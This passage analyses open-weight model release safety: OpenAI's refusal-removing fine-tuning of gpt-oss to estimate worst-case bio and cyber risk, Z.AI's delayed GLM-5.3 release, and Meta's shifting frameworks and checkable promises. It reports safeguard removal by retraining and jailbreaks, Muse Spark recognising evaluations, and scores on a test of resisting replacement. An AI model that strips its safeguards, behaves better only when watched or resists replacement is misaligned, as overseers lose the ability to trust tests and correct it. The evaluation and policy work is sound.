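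The team compared its results with o3's because OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology comparison, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse. They also compared gpt-oss's biology scores with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much it would add to what people could already download.

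Retraining made the biggest difference in biology. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. The retrained version was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

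One biology test counts somewhat against the idea that gpt-oss added little. Biologists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used in the lab that couldn't be found online, then introduced mistakes for the models to diagnose. Even before retraining, gpt-oss clearly beat the three other open-weight models on this test. On most of the other tests, at least one of those models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

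Retraining barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps, every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. The model's failures came mostly from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from the hacking itself.

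An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live server, but a well-funded group searching published code for security holes could make them in private.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

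The team did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. But it may have understated the worst case, because its training sets were small and the software around the model was basic. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which more elaborate software improved performance. The understatement is likely to grow, since an attacker in 2027 can run the 2025 weights with whatever tools exist by then.

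OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was judging. It kept the retrained weights private and only outlined its methods, which was sensible because a full description would have helped attackers. Outsiders with enough money can still repeat the attack on the published weights, but by then a worse result can only serve as a warning about a model that people already have.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

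Z.AI took a different precaution a year later. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, a model with 753 billion weights, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find such flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But according to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's cyber ability developed "faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used against OpenAI's agents that summer, and all the improvement came from later training. On one test of exploiting vulnerabilities, with a six-hour limit per task, GLM-5.2 completed 39 of 869 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

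Surprises like this are a good reason for staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually. Casper and colleagues explain that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before anyone has the weights.

Three Z.AI employees co-wrote the framework with Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, so its description of the release is close to the company's own. According to the framework, vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But the framework's source for this is Z.AI's statement of 14 August, which is evidence only of what the company intended.

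Other accounts differ. Kylon's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 for coding and cyber defense* reported that subscribers to Z.AI's coding plan already had the model, with the API and weights still to come. Both versions could be right, because Z.AI kept the most sensitive exploit features for its vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The length of the delay is also uncertain. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of evaluation with partners, but noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the weights to 25 August, three days early. Three days matter little in themselves, but outsiders can check whether a developer kept a promise to wait two weeks by comparing dates.

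The delay gave defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before the model's release. eWeek reports that Z.AI's new disclosure ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. If maintainers fixed these in August, attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September would have found fewer of them. But a fix protects only people who install it, and that can take months, as it did with Log4j.

Two weeks without incident would also be weak evidence that the weights were safe to publish. Z.AI said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training is part of the weights. Partners who tested the model with all three protections were testing something safer than what people later downloaded, unless Z.AI also gave them a version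 without the screening and monitoring.

OpenAI's method would have addressed this directly, because its researchers removed the refusals and measured what the model could still do. Z.AI's model card gives scores on sixteen benchmarks but none for a deliberately modified version, and it does not include the security partners' findings. Z.AI may have run such tests without reporting them in the card. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

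Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI works with Z.AI, so Wagner is not a neutral source, but an earlier case would disprove his claim.

### Lower limits for open weights

In their joint framework, Concordia AI and Z.AI ask developers to set lower limits for a model they plan to publish than for one they plan to host. A model that helps somewhat with cyberattacks might be tolerable behind an API, where the developer can ban attackers, but too dangerous to publish.

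Tse and colleagues also argue that a published model is available to every kind of attacker at once. They sort attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who copy jailbreaks from the internet to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. The groups can help one another, even unintentionally. Once a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. A developer therefore has to judge the model by what the most capable group could make it do.

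The framework asks the developer to weigh four things together, without reducing them to a single number: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the limit when the first three outweigh the fourth. This is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it makes cheating hard to catch, because two companies could weigh the same evidence, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the framework. The fourth factor is especially hard to judge because downloaded weights reach the countries with the weakest defences as well as the strongest, and it is not obvious which of them the developer should consider.

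The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with extra precautions. The developer can release the model in stages, offer it through an API, or limit it to vetted researchers or particular uses.
- **Red:** The risk is unacceptable. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

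The yellow zone is the difficult one, because most of its precautions end once the weights are public. If a company puts a model in the yellow zone in mid-August and releases it at the end of the month, something should have changed in between. The company might have strengthened the model's refusals, defenders might have repaired the software it could attack, or new tests might have shown that the first estimate of the risk was too high. Without such a change, staging only postpones the risk. Z.AI could cite its disclosure ledger as such a change for GLM-5.3, though the model card does not say which zone the model was in or why the company decided it was ready.

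Tse and colleagues concede that if a published model later proves to belong in the red zone, the response has to come from the wider "ecosystem", which in practice means the sites and companies that distribute or host the model. They can check their customers' identities and monitor use, but someone who already has the weights can avoid all of them.

The framework also calls for new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or method of release. For example, a company that relied on its GLM-5.2 results to assess GLM-5.3, because the two models share a base, would have missed a threefold increase in the number of exploitation tasks the model could complete.

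Z.AI develops open-weight models, so these rules will apply to it, which makes them more credible than the same rules from a company that releases no weights. It also has a commercial interest in keeping them loose. The requirements are strictest for developers whose models exceed the best closed ones and lightest for those well behind, which suits a company trying to catch up with American rivals. But the framework also describes worst-case tests with harmful fine-tuning as "a necessary step" before an open release. The framework appeared after GLM-5.3, so Z.AI's next large release will be a fairer test of whether the company follows it.

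### Small steps

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that people could already download. It was trying to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little after publishing weights.

There is a strong case for judging a release by how much risk it adds to what is already available. If an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face, withholding a second one protects nobody, and it denies researchers and hospitals whatever the second does better. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, but they say most current evaluations don't make this comparison systematically.

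How much a release appears to add can depend on the test. On CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities, Z.AI's model card gives GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, 80.0, which looks like a small step. On ExploitBench, which measures how well models develop working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, and only two other models in the card's table, both closed and American, scored above 40. A company that wanted to show that its release added little could report only the first test.

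Comparing a model's capabilities with those of hosted models can also understate the risk of releasing its weights. GLM-5.3 scored less than one point higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, but Anthropic can ban people who misuse Fable, as it banned GTG-1002 from Claude, and Z.AI cannot ban anyone from a downloaded copy. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting up a harmful task. That is a fair upper limit, but an attacker who has to evade detection for weeks is worse off than one who has the weights.

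Open-weight models can become dangerous through a series of small increases, even if each developer accurately compares its model with those already available. Suppose a score of 75 on some test would mean serious danger, and the best open-weight model scores 60. A developer releases a model that scores 63 and argues, correctly, that it adds only three points. The next developer compares its model with the one that scored 63 and releases it with a score of 66. After five such releases, the best open-weight model scores 75, although no single release looked reckless.

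Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They thought even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different limit.

A fixed limit would stop the drift if every developer kept to it. One developer can promise not to publish a model that scores above 72, whatever its rivals have released, and outsiders could check its published scores against that limit, but it cannot promise that its rivals will do the same. Once a rival publishes a model that scores 80, the developer protects almost nobody by stopping at 72, and it has a reasonable argument for abandoning its limit.

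## Which promises Meta has made, and which of them it could break

Meta set its first limits on dangerous models in February 2025 and rewrote them in April 2026, the day before it announced Muse Spark. In the first version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) promised to stop developing models in its most dangerous category and not to release models in the next category down. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lets Meta go ahead in both cases if its safeguards are good enough.

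Meta also made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, but the framework covers severe risks in far more detail.

### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Both versions start from disasters that Meta wants to prevent and describe "threat scenarios", which are ways AI could help bring them about. In one scenario, a small group with little training learns enough science to carry out complex chemical or biological work. In another, AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of experts would need at least a month to find. Meta tests how much a model would help and gives it one of three ratings. ("Mitigations" is the industry's word for safeguards.)

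| Rating | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop development" if the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | "Develop with Mitigations" if further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| High | "Do not release" if the model makes a threat scenario significantly easier without enabling it | "Deploy with mitigations" if deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
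| Moderate | "Release" if the model gives no significant help | "Deploy" if the model could not substantially contribute |

Meta discloses the change in a log at the end of the 2026 version, where it lists the old and new labels and explains that "all thresholds now permit proceeding with sufficient mitigations".

The old rules were less strict than their labels suggest. In 2025 Meta already planned to add safeguards to a high-risk model until the risk was moderate, and to pause a critical model only until it found adequate safeguards. It would also have rated very few models critical, because it reserved that rating for cases in which the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either, so neither model would be rated critical.

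The new version applies Meta's high rating to more models. A model now needs only to be "a material factor" in a disaster to receive it. Meta also lowered its standard for a serious cyberattack. The 2025 test was whether a model could break into a corporate network that had every security update and followed best practice. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Meta's cyber thresholds as very high. The 2026 test refers to networks with security typical of their kind. Meta also added a third area of risk, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system.

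The framework applies only to what Meta calls "Frontier AI", and Meta has also changed that definition. Under the 2025 version, a model had to at least match the most advanced models in existence, so if Meta trailed its rivals, it could argue that none of its models counted. Under the 2026 version, a model also counts if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in any of the risk areas, or if Meta used at least 10^26 operations to train it.

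Meta now rates more models as dangerous but restricts them less. Outsiders could have checked compliance with a flat ban on releasing high-risk models by looking at a model's rating and whether Meta had released it. To show that Meta has broken the new rule, they would have to prove that its safeguards were inadequate, and Meta decides what counts as adequate.

The timing looks suspicious because Meta dated the new version 7 April 2026 and the next day announced Muse Spark, whose chemical and biological capabilities it rated as probably high before safeguards. But Meta might have released Muse Spark under the old rules too, since they also allowed it to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate. Meta could even have argued that the old framework didn't cover the model, because it was well behind Anthropic's best in cybersecurity. Still, critics could have quoted the old framework's statement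 that "we will not release the frontier AI externally".

### Eighteen promises

The table below counts a promise if Meta states in the 2026 version that it will perform a particular act or routinely does so. An act that Meta mentions several times counts once. Hopes and intentions don't count. In 2025, for example, Meta wrote that it intended to "continue to openly release models", so it changed its plans but didn't break a promise when it withheld Muse Spark's weights a year later. The table also excludes Zuckerberg's wish for American open models to be the best in the world, which Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quotes from his August essay.

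The eighteen are a selection of the promises that bear most on releasing a model. Meta doesn't group them in this way, so the sorting is a matter of interpretation, and another reader might move a few of them. The four groups are:

- **Before release or in writing:** Meta can keep the promise by testing a model, deciding whether to release it, or publishing a document, whatever happens to the copies.
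- **Hosted only:** Meta can keep the promise only where people use the model through its own services.
- **All deployments:** Meta's wording covers open weights too, but on downloaded copies it would need powers it no longer has.
- **Too conditional:** Meta decides when the promise applies or what satisfies it, so outsiders could hardly show a breach.

| Promise | Group | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
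| Rate a model's risk before adding safeguards | Before release or in writing | Releasing a model without a rating |
| Deploy a high-risk model only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Before release or in writing | Deploying it while the risk is still high |
| Before publishing weights, train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do | Before release or in writing | Publishing the weights without this test |
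| Hold back a model that does well on simple hacking tests until Meta has run harder ones | Before release or in writing | Deploying it first |
| Publish a preparedness report for each open or closed release of Frontier AI | Before release or in writing | Publishing no report, though "timely" sets no date |
| Update the report when a change, such as opening a closed model, alters the risk | Before release or in writing | Leaving the old report in place |
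| Publish a specification of how models should behave, and test them against it | Before release or in writing | Publishing no specification or no results |
| Record and justify changes to the framework | Before release or in writing | Changing a rule without explanation |
| Watch for malicious cyber use "across our products" | Hosted only | Failing to monitor a Meta service |
| Assess a more capable model before trying it on a small share of product users | Hosted only | Starting the trial without an assessment |
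| Retest a model with strong hacking skills behind the filters, usage limits and logs available to it | Hosted only | Skipping the retest |
| Keep monitoring whether chemical and biological safeguards work | All deployments | Unclear for downloaded copies |
| Keep required safeguards in place throughout a model's life | All deployments | Read literally, any user who removes them |
| Keep equivalent safeguards on slightly modified models | All deployments | A stranger's unprotected derivative, if the rule covers other people's changes |
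| Run a programme that identifies incidents and reports critical ones | All deployments | Having no such programme |
| Continue developing a critical model only if risks are "within acceptable levels" | Too conditional | Meta decides what is acceptable |
| Give authorities a summary of risks from Meta's internal use of its models, "as appropriate" | Too conditional | Meta decides when this is appropriate |
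| Protect a critical model's weights as far as is "commercially practicable" | Too conditional | Meta decides what is practicable |

Anyone who wants to hold Meta to its promises about a published model has to rely mainly on the eight in the first group. Some of these are easy to check, such as promises to publish a report. The promises about testing are harder to check, because outsiders usually learn about a company's tests from the company.

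Meta's rule on hacking tests is unusually exact. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of several simple challenges. If the model solves at least 75 percent of them in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and won't deploy it until harder tests are complete. An employee who saw Meta deploy such a model before then could prove a breach. The limit is also cautious. If every challenge were equally difficult and every attempt independent, a model with a 13 percent chance of success on each attempt would reach it, because 1 − 0.87^10 is about 0.75.

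Meta says it is developing a way for staff to report violations of the framework confidentially, and promises to protect them from retaliation. The reports go to its internal governance team, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Either officer can approve a release, so a complaint may go to the person it is about. The board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance in general, but the framework gives independent directors no part in deciding whether to release a model.

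### Monitoring without a view

Meta promises to watch for malicious cyber use "across our products". If "products" means services such as the Meta AI assistant, the Meta Model API and Muse Code, Meta can keep the promise in full, because all their traffic passes through its own computers. The promise then wouldn't cover copies of Muse Spark Open on other people's machines, so Meta wouldn't break it by failing to notice a hacker who used one.

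The matching promise for chemical and biological risks has no such limit. Meta says that after deployment it will "continue to monitor for the efficacy of our mitigations", and elsewhere the framework defines deployment to include publishing a model's weights. Read literally, the promise commits Meta to checking whether safeguards still work on computers it can't observe.

A more generous reading is that Meta will try each newly discovered jailbreak on its own copy of the model, fine-tune that copy as an attacker would, and test the derivatives that people publish on Hugging Face. These tests would be well worth doing, and would show whether the safeguards can fail, though not how often they do. Meta could keep this promise, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had, because the framework doesn't commit Meta to publishing the results or to testing at any particular interval.

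Another clause is harder to reconcile with publishing a model's weights. Once a model's capabilities reach one of Meta's thresholds, "mitigations would be required throughout the model lifecycle". Meta can meet that requirement for a hosted model by keeping its filters on until it shuts the model down. But Meta cannot shut down a published model, and people can remove its safeguards on the day of release. It would be unreasonable to accuse Meta of a breach each time that happened, so the clause makes sense only if Meta wrote it for hosted models.

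In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that introduced the new version of its framework, Meta says its standards apply to all its frontier deployments, "open, controlled API access, or closed". It also says it monitors live traffic because "no evaluation is exhaustive". That is a good reason, and it applies equally to open models, but they give Meta no live traffic to monitor.

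Meta acknowledged this gap more clearly in 2025, when its list of research aims included better ways of monitoring "open source AI models" after release. In the 2026 list, the aim is to monitor "models" after deployment. The new wording still covers open models but no longer shows that they pose a special problem.

### An incident clause without a deadline

Meta devotes two sentences to incident response. It says that risk management has to prepare for unexpected events, and that it maintains a "comprehensive global incident response program", which identifies incidents from internal and external sources and reports critical ones "as appropriate".

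Meta relies almost entirely on external sources to learn about incidents involving downloaded copies, so it helps that the clause includes these sources. But Meta doesn't say what makes an incident critical, who should receive the report, or how soon. It could take a year to report a serious attack and still claim the timing was appropriate.

Kitson reports that Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which would have set deadlines for reporting incidents. Meta still has legal duties to report incidents in the EU and California if a model is large enough to be covered, and it can break those duties whatever its own framework says. By leaving deadlines out of the framework, Meta avoided adding a promise that outsiders could check against a date.

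In the framework, Meta also promises to promptly update the preparedness report if a model is involved in a "major incident" that materially changes Meta's view of the risk. The update could help people who use a derivative of the model, because the report is public, unlike the incident reports that California receives.

### Passing marks for refusals

Meta gives example thresholds for a few of its safeguards. One uses BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. To be acceptable for release, a model rated above moderate should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time under a typical range of attacks. A model could therefore meet the threshold while giving unsafe answers to 60 percent of requests under those attacks.

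Muse Spark did much better than the first of these limits. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, it refused or answered safely 98 percent of the time, ahead of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Meta tested the complete deployed system, so the score doesn't show how the weights would do alone.

An open release also faces stronger attacks. Meta says that when it tests safeguards for open weights, it would consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through continued training. It doesn't say whether the 40 percent limit applies to such attacks. If the limit does apply, a published model would have to keep refusing two in five dangerous requests after someone had retrained it to comply.

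That would be a demanding standard. After fine-tuning, a small model protected by PATCHER, the defence from Tsinghua, gave safe answers to 82 percent of harmful requests in one test, which would pass, but to only 29 percent in its worst case, which would not. The tests used different requests and a far smaller model, so the results can't be used to predict how Muse Spark would do. But they show that the choice of attack could decide whether a model passes. If the limit covers only jailbreaks, Meta has set no number for fine-tuning, the attack that matters most once the weights are public.

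Meta gives two more examples for loss of control. A model should score at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50 percent on a test of agentic misalignment, which measures behaviour such as resisting replacement. Muse Spark scored 89.1 percent on MASK and 47.7 percent on the misalignment test, 2.3 points below the limit. The 50 percent limit is lax, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on that test.

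Numbers like these can make a vague assurance specific enough to break, but Meta calls them illustrative and says it may revise them. If a future model scored 55 on the misalignment test, Meta could release it and truthfully say that the framework had only given an example.

### Whether Muse Glimmer was "Frontier AI"

None of these promises applied to Muse Glimmer if it fell outside Meta's definition of Frontier AI. In the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's copy of Glimmer on Hugging Face, Meta says Glimmer fell outside the definition because it is "generally less capable than Muse Spark".

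Under Meta's framework, a model counts as Frontier AI if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in *any* of the risk areas, even if it is weaker overall. A small model that was unusually good at hacking would qualify. A model also counts if it is likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. Meta had found this about Muse Spark.

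For chemistry and biology, the published scores support Meta. Glimmer scored lower than Muse Spark on all six tests that Meta reported for both. The gap was only 1.9 points on one multiple-choice biology test and 3.4 on another test, but nearly 13 on VCT, which covers practical virology problems. Meta also tested Glimmer on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers and again rated the risk moderate or lower.

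Meta inferred Glimmer's cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings without running separate tests. It rated Glimmer moderate or lower in both areas because Glimmer is broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received that rating. The inference is reasonable for a smaller model trained to imitate Muse Spark, but it is weaker evidence than a test would be, and Meta can't correct a mistake because it has published the weights.

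The definition also has a computing power threshold of 10^26 operations. The card doesn't include a figure for Glimmer, but the model is almost certainly too small to have needed that many.

Meta was therefore probably right that Glimmer wasn't Frontier AI, and it didn't have to publish a preparedness report. It appears not to have published a separate one, but it briefly described its findings in the model card and referred readers to the Muse Spark report for its methods. Meta deserves some credit for doing more than the framework required. But because the assessment was voluntary, Meta could have omitted it without breaking any promise, even though people went on to download the model more than a hundred thousand times a month.

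Meta also argued in the card that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because larger open-weight models were more capable. OpenAI relied on the same kind of comparison with existing models for gpt-oss. The comparison is persuasive for Glimmer, which scored 37 percent on VCT, while Google's Gemma model of similar size scored 43.5 percent and the much larger Kimi K3 scored 48 percent.

### What opening Muse Spark would require

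The case for opening Muse Spark is harder to make. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the first version would materially help someone with a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model high. It then reduced the rating to moderate or lower with three kinds of safeguard:

- The model and the system around it refuse dangerous requests.
- Meta detects people who persistently try to misuse the model, and deters them.
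- Meta monitors long-term behaviour for signs of a possible attacker.

The second and third depend on seeing what users do over time, so they disappear when Meta publishes the weights. Part of the first remains because the training to refuse is in the weights, but any filters around the model are lost. A moderate rating for the hosted version is therefore weak evidence of what a published version's rating should be.

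The risk didn't shrink in later versions. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta also could not rule out a high cybersecurity rating before safeguards. Muse Spark Open is based on version 1.2, which came out in August and is unlikely to be less capable than 1.1.

Under the April framework, Meta would have to do four things before or soon after opening a model like this:

1. Train a copy in the dangerous subjects to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it. For cybersecurity, this may raise the rating, since Meta rates each type of deployment separately and counts what fine-tuning adds only when users can fine-tune.
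2. Test the safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model.
3. If the model is high-risk without safeguards, show that the ones left in the weights reduce the risk to moderate or lower.
4. Update the preparedness report promptly.

The third step is the difficult one. For chemical and biological risks, Meta says it won't deploy a high-risk model externally without "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attack. Yet none of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested survived full-strength tampering. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up better, but Meta would have had to do that before it trained Muse Spark, and a user could still supply the missing material in a prompt. Meta says it filters training data but doesn't say what it removes.

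Meta could instead conclude that the model isn't high-risk, for example by arguing that people can already get the same help from other open models. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the obstacles that hold attackers back. One of those models scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56.3 against 50) and equalled it on carrying out an attack, although Muse Spark led on chemical threats.

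The 2026 framework leaves less room for this argument than the old one did. The 2025 version covered only disasters that people could not already cause with "existing tools and resources", which might include other companies' AI. The 2026 version compares against existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a disaster doesn't fall outside the framework just because a rival's model already makes it possible. This makes it harder for companies to justify increasingly dangerous releases by pointing to one another's, and is probably the new version's best improvement.

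Every step also relies on tests before release, and these are less reliable for Muse Spark. Apollo Research, an independent group that tests AI for deception, found that the model recognised evaluations more often than any other Apollo had observed, and a model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual. Meta investigated and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. That is fairly reassuring for a hosted model, because Meta can keep monitoring its behaviour, but Meta would have less chance of discovering that the tests were misleading if it published the model.

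When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it said the model had passed release criteria from the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). This framework is newer than the April one, has a different name, and may have different rules on opening a model. Meta had replaced "Do not release" only six months earlier.

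The full evaluation report that Meta promised for Muse Spark Open should show which route it took. If the report shows that the safeguards survived retraining attacks, Meta has done something independent researchers have not yet managed. If it rates the model moderate even without safeguards, Meta should explain why, since it could not give version 1.1 that rating.

### How soon the reports appear

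Meta has a fairly good record of publishing reports on its hosted models. The report for the first Muse Spark is dated 28 April 2026, twenty days after the launch. Meta then wrote a separate one, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, for a mode in which several copies of the model work together on a problem for longer. The Muse Spark 1.1 report followed in July.

Meta first published a model card for Muse Wonder, its most capable model. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that a full report would be "available soon", and said the same about Muse Spark Open a few days later.

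The April framework calls only for a report "in a timely manner", which allows Meta to publish the model first. A delay of twenty days does little harm with Muse Wonder, because Meta can still add a filter or suspend the model if outside experts find a serious gap in the tests. The same delay with Muse Spark Open means experts can object only after people have downloaded the weights. An update that Meta publishes "promptly" after opening a model has the same weakness. Meta could fix this by promising to publish the report a fixed number of days before the weights, and anyone could then check the dates.

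### Other companies' promises

Meta makes many of the same promises as its rivals because it runs the same kind of business. Fortune notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta says his company generally does the same, for security and performance reasons. Because Meta hosts Muse Wonder itself, it can make the usual promises about monitoring and bans, and it could also break them.

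OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also published frameworks that link tests for severe risks to safeguards. How firmly a company commits itself matters more than how many clauses its framework has, since one company may spread over five sentences what another puts in one. The *Meta Frontier AI Framework* critique found Meta's 2025 promises very general, much like OpenAI's. Meta's 2026 version is more specific about testing and reporting but gives the company more freedom to proceed.

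Meta's list of safety promises for hosted models has no obvious gap. It covers tests before release, conditions for deployment, public reports and monitoring after release. The list is shorter only for models whose weights Meta publishes, and the same is true of OpenAI with gpt-oss.

Meta can therefore be able to keep a promise for one of its models but not for another, even when the two share a base model, as Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Spark Open do. If Meta stopped looking for hackers among the users of Muse Spark 1.3, it would break its promise to monitor its products. It cannot look for them among people who run Muse Spark Open on their own machines, and on the narrow reading of "our products" it never promised to.

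## What a short list of breaches shows when there were fewer promises to break

Journalists and campaigners often judge AI companies by the promises they have broken. This holds each company to its own word, but a company that promises less has less to break, and publishing a model's weights rules out several of the usual promises. Two equally careless developers could therefore have quite different records, and simple probability shows how different.

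### Counting the breaches that come to light

A breach enters the public record only if a promise comes due, the company breaks it, and outsiders find out. If n promises come due, the company breaks each with probability b, and outsiders find out about each breach with probability d, the record will contain n × b × d breaches on average.

If a company promises to publish a report with every release, three releases give it three chances to break the promise. It has no chance to break a promise about how to handle a critical model until it builds one. If Muse Glimmer fell outside Meta's definition of Frontier AI, as Meta says, then Meta had no chance to breach that framework with Glimmer, and even a careless company would have had no breaches.

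Each promise has a chance of 1 − bd of producing no recorded breach, so the chance of a clean record is (1 − bd)^n. This formula assumes that b and d are the same for every promise and that the promises are independent, meaning that breaking one makes the company no more likely to break another, and getting caught once makes it no more likely to be caught again. The values of n, b and d below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any AI company.

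Suppose that 20 promises came due for a hosted developer and 8 for an open-weight developer. Both break one promise in ten, and outsiders notice half of the breaches, so b is 0.1 and d is 0.5. The hosted developer can expect one recorded breach and has a 36 percent chance of a clean record (0.95^20). The open-weight developer can expect 0.4 recorded breaches and has a 66 percent chance of a clean record (0.95^8), nearly twice as high, even though both break promises at the same rate.

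If people judge companies by the number of breaches alone, they also discourage companies from making promises, because each promise either company adds raises its expected number of recorded breaches by 0.05, however useful the promise is.

### How much a clean record reveals

Suppose a reliable developer breaks 2 percent of its promises and an unreliable one breaks 20 percent. The more their chances of a clean record differ, the more strongly a clean record suggests that a developer is reliable.

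| | Chance of a clean record if reliable | Chance if unreliable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 promises, half of breaches noticed | 82% | 12% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 8 promises, half of breaches noticed | 92% | 43% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 8 promises, every breach noticed | 85% | 17% | 5.1 to 1 |

If someone initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, these ratios imply that they should be 87 percent confident it is reliable after a clean record on 20 promises. With 8 promises, the figure is only 68 percent, or 84 percent if outsiders would have noticed every breach.

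A few promises that outsiders can check may therefore provide better evidence of reliability than a long list that they cannot. With these two developers, keeping one fully checkable promise favours the reliable one by 1.23 to 1 (0.98 divided by 0.80). If outsiders would notice only one breach in ten, seeing no breach of a promise favours the reliable developer by only 1.02 to 1. Seeing none across a dozen such promises raises the ratio to 1.24 to 1, about the same as for one promise that anyone can check.

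The independence assumption probably makes long lists look more informative than they are. A company rushing to beat a rival might skip a test, rate its model carelessly and publish its report late. In the extreme case, where a company breaks all its promises or none and outsiders detect every breach or none, 20 promises are no more informative than one.

A clean record on a short list is weak evidence of reliability if the promises are easy to keep. Suppose the unreliable developer had only a 4 percent chance of breaking each of its eight promises. Even if outsiders noticed every breach, a clean record would favour the reliable developer by only 1.2 to 1.

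The number of promises also affects how to read a single breach, though headlines about a broken promise rarely mention how many others the company kept. If outsiders notice half of all breaches, exactly one recorded breach among 8 promises favours the view that the developer is unreliable by 5.1 to 1. One among 20 favours it by only 1.6 to 1, because even a fairly reliable company will sometimes break one of so many promises.

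### What outsiders can check with the weights

Publishing a model's weights makes some claims about it much easier to check. Anyone with a copy can test the model without asking the developer, and the developer cannot swap in a better-behaved version partway through the test.

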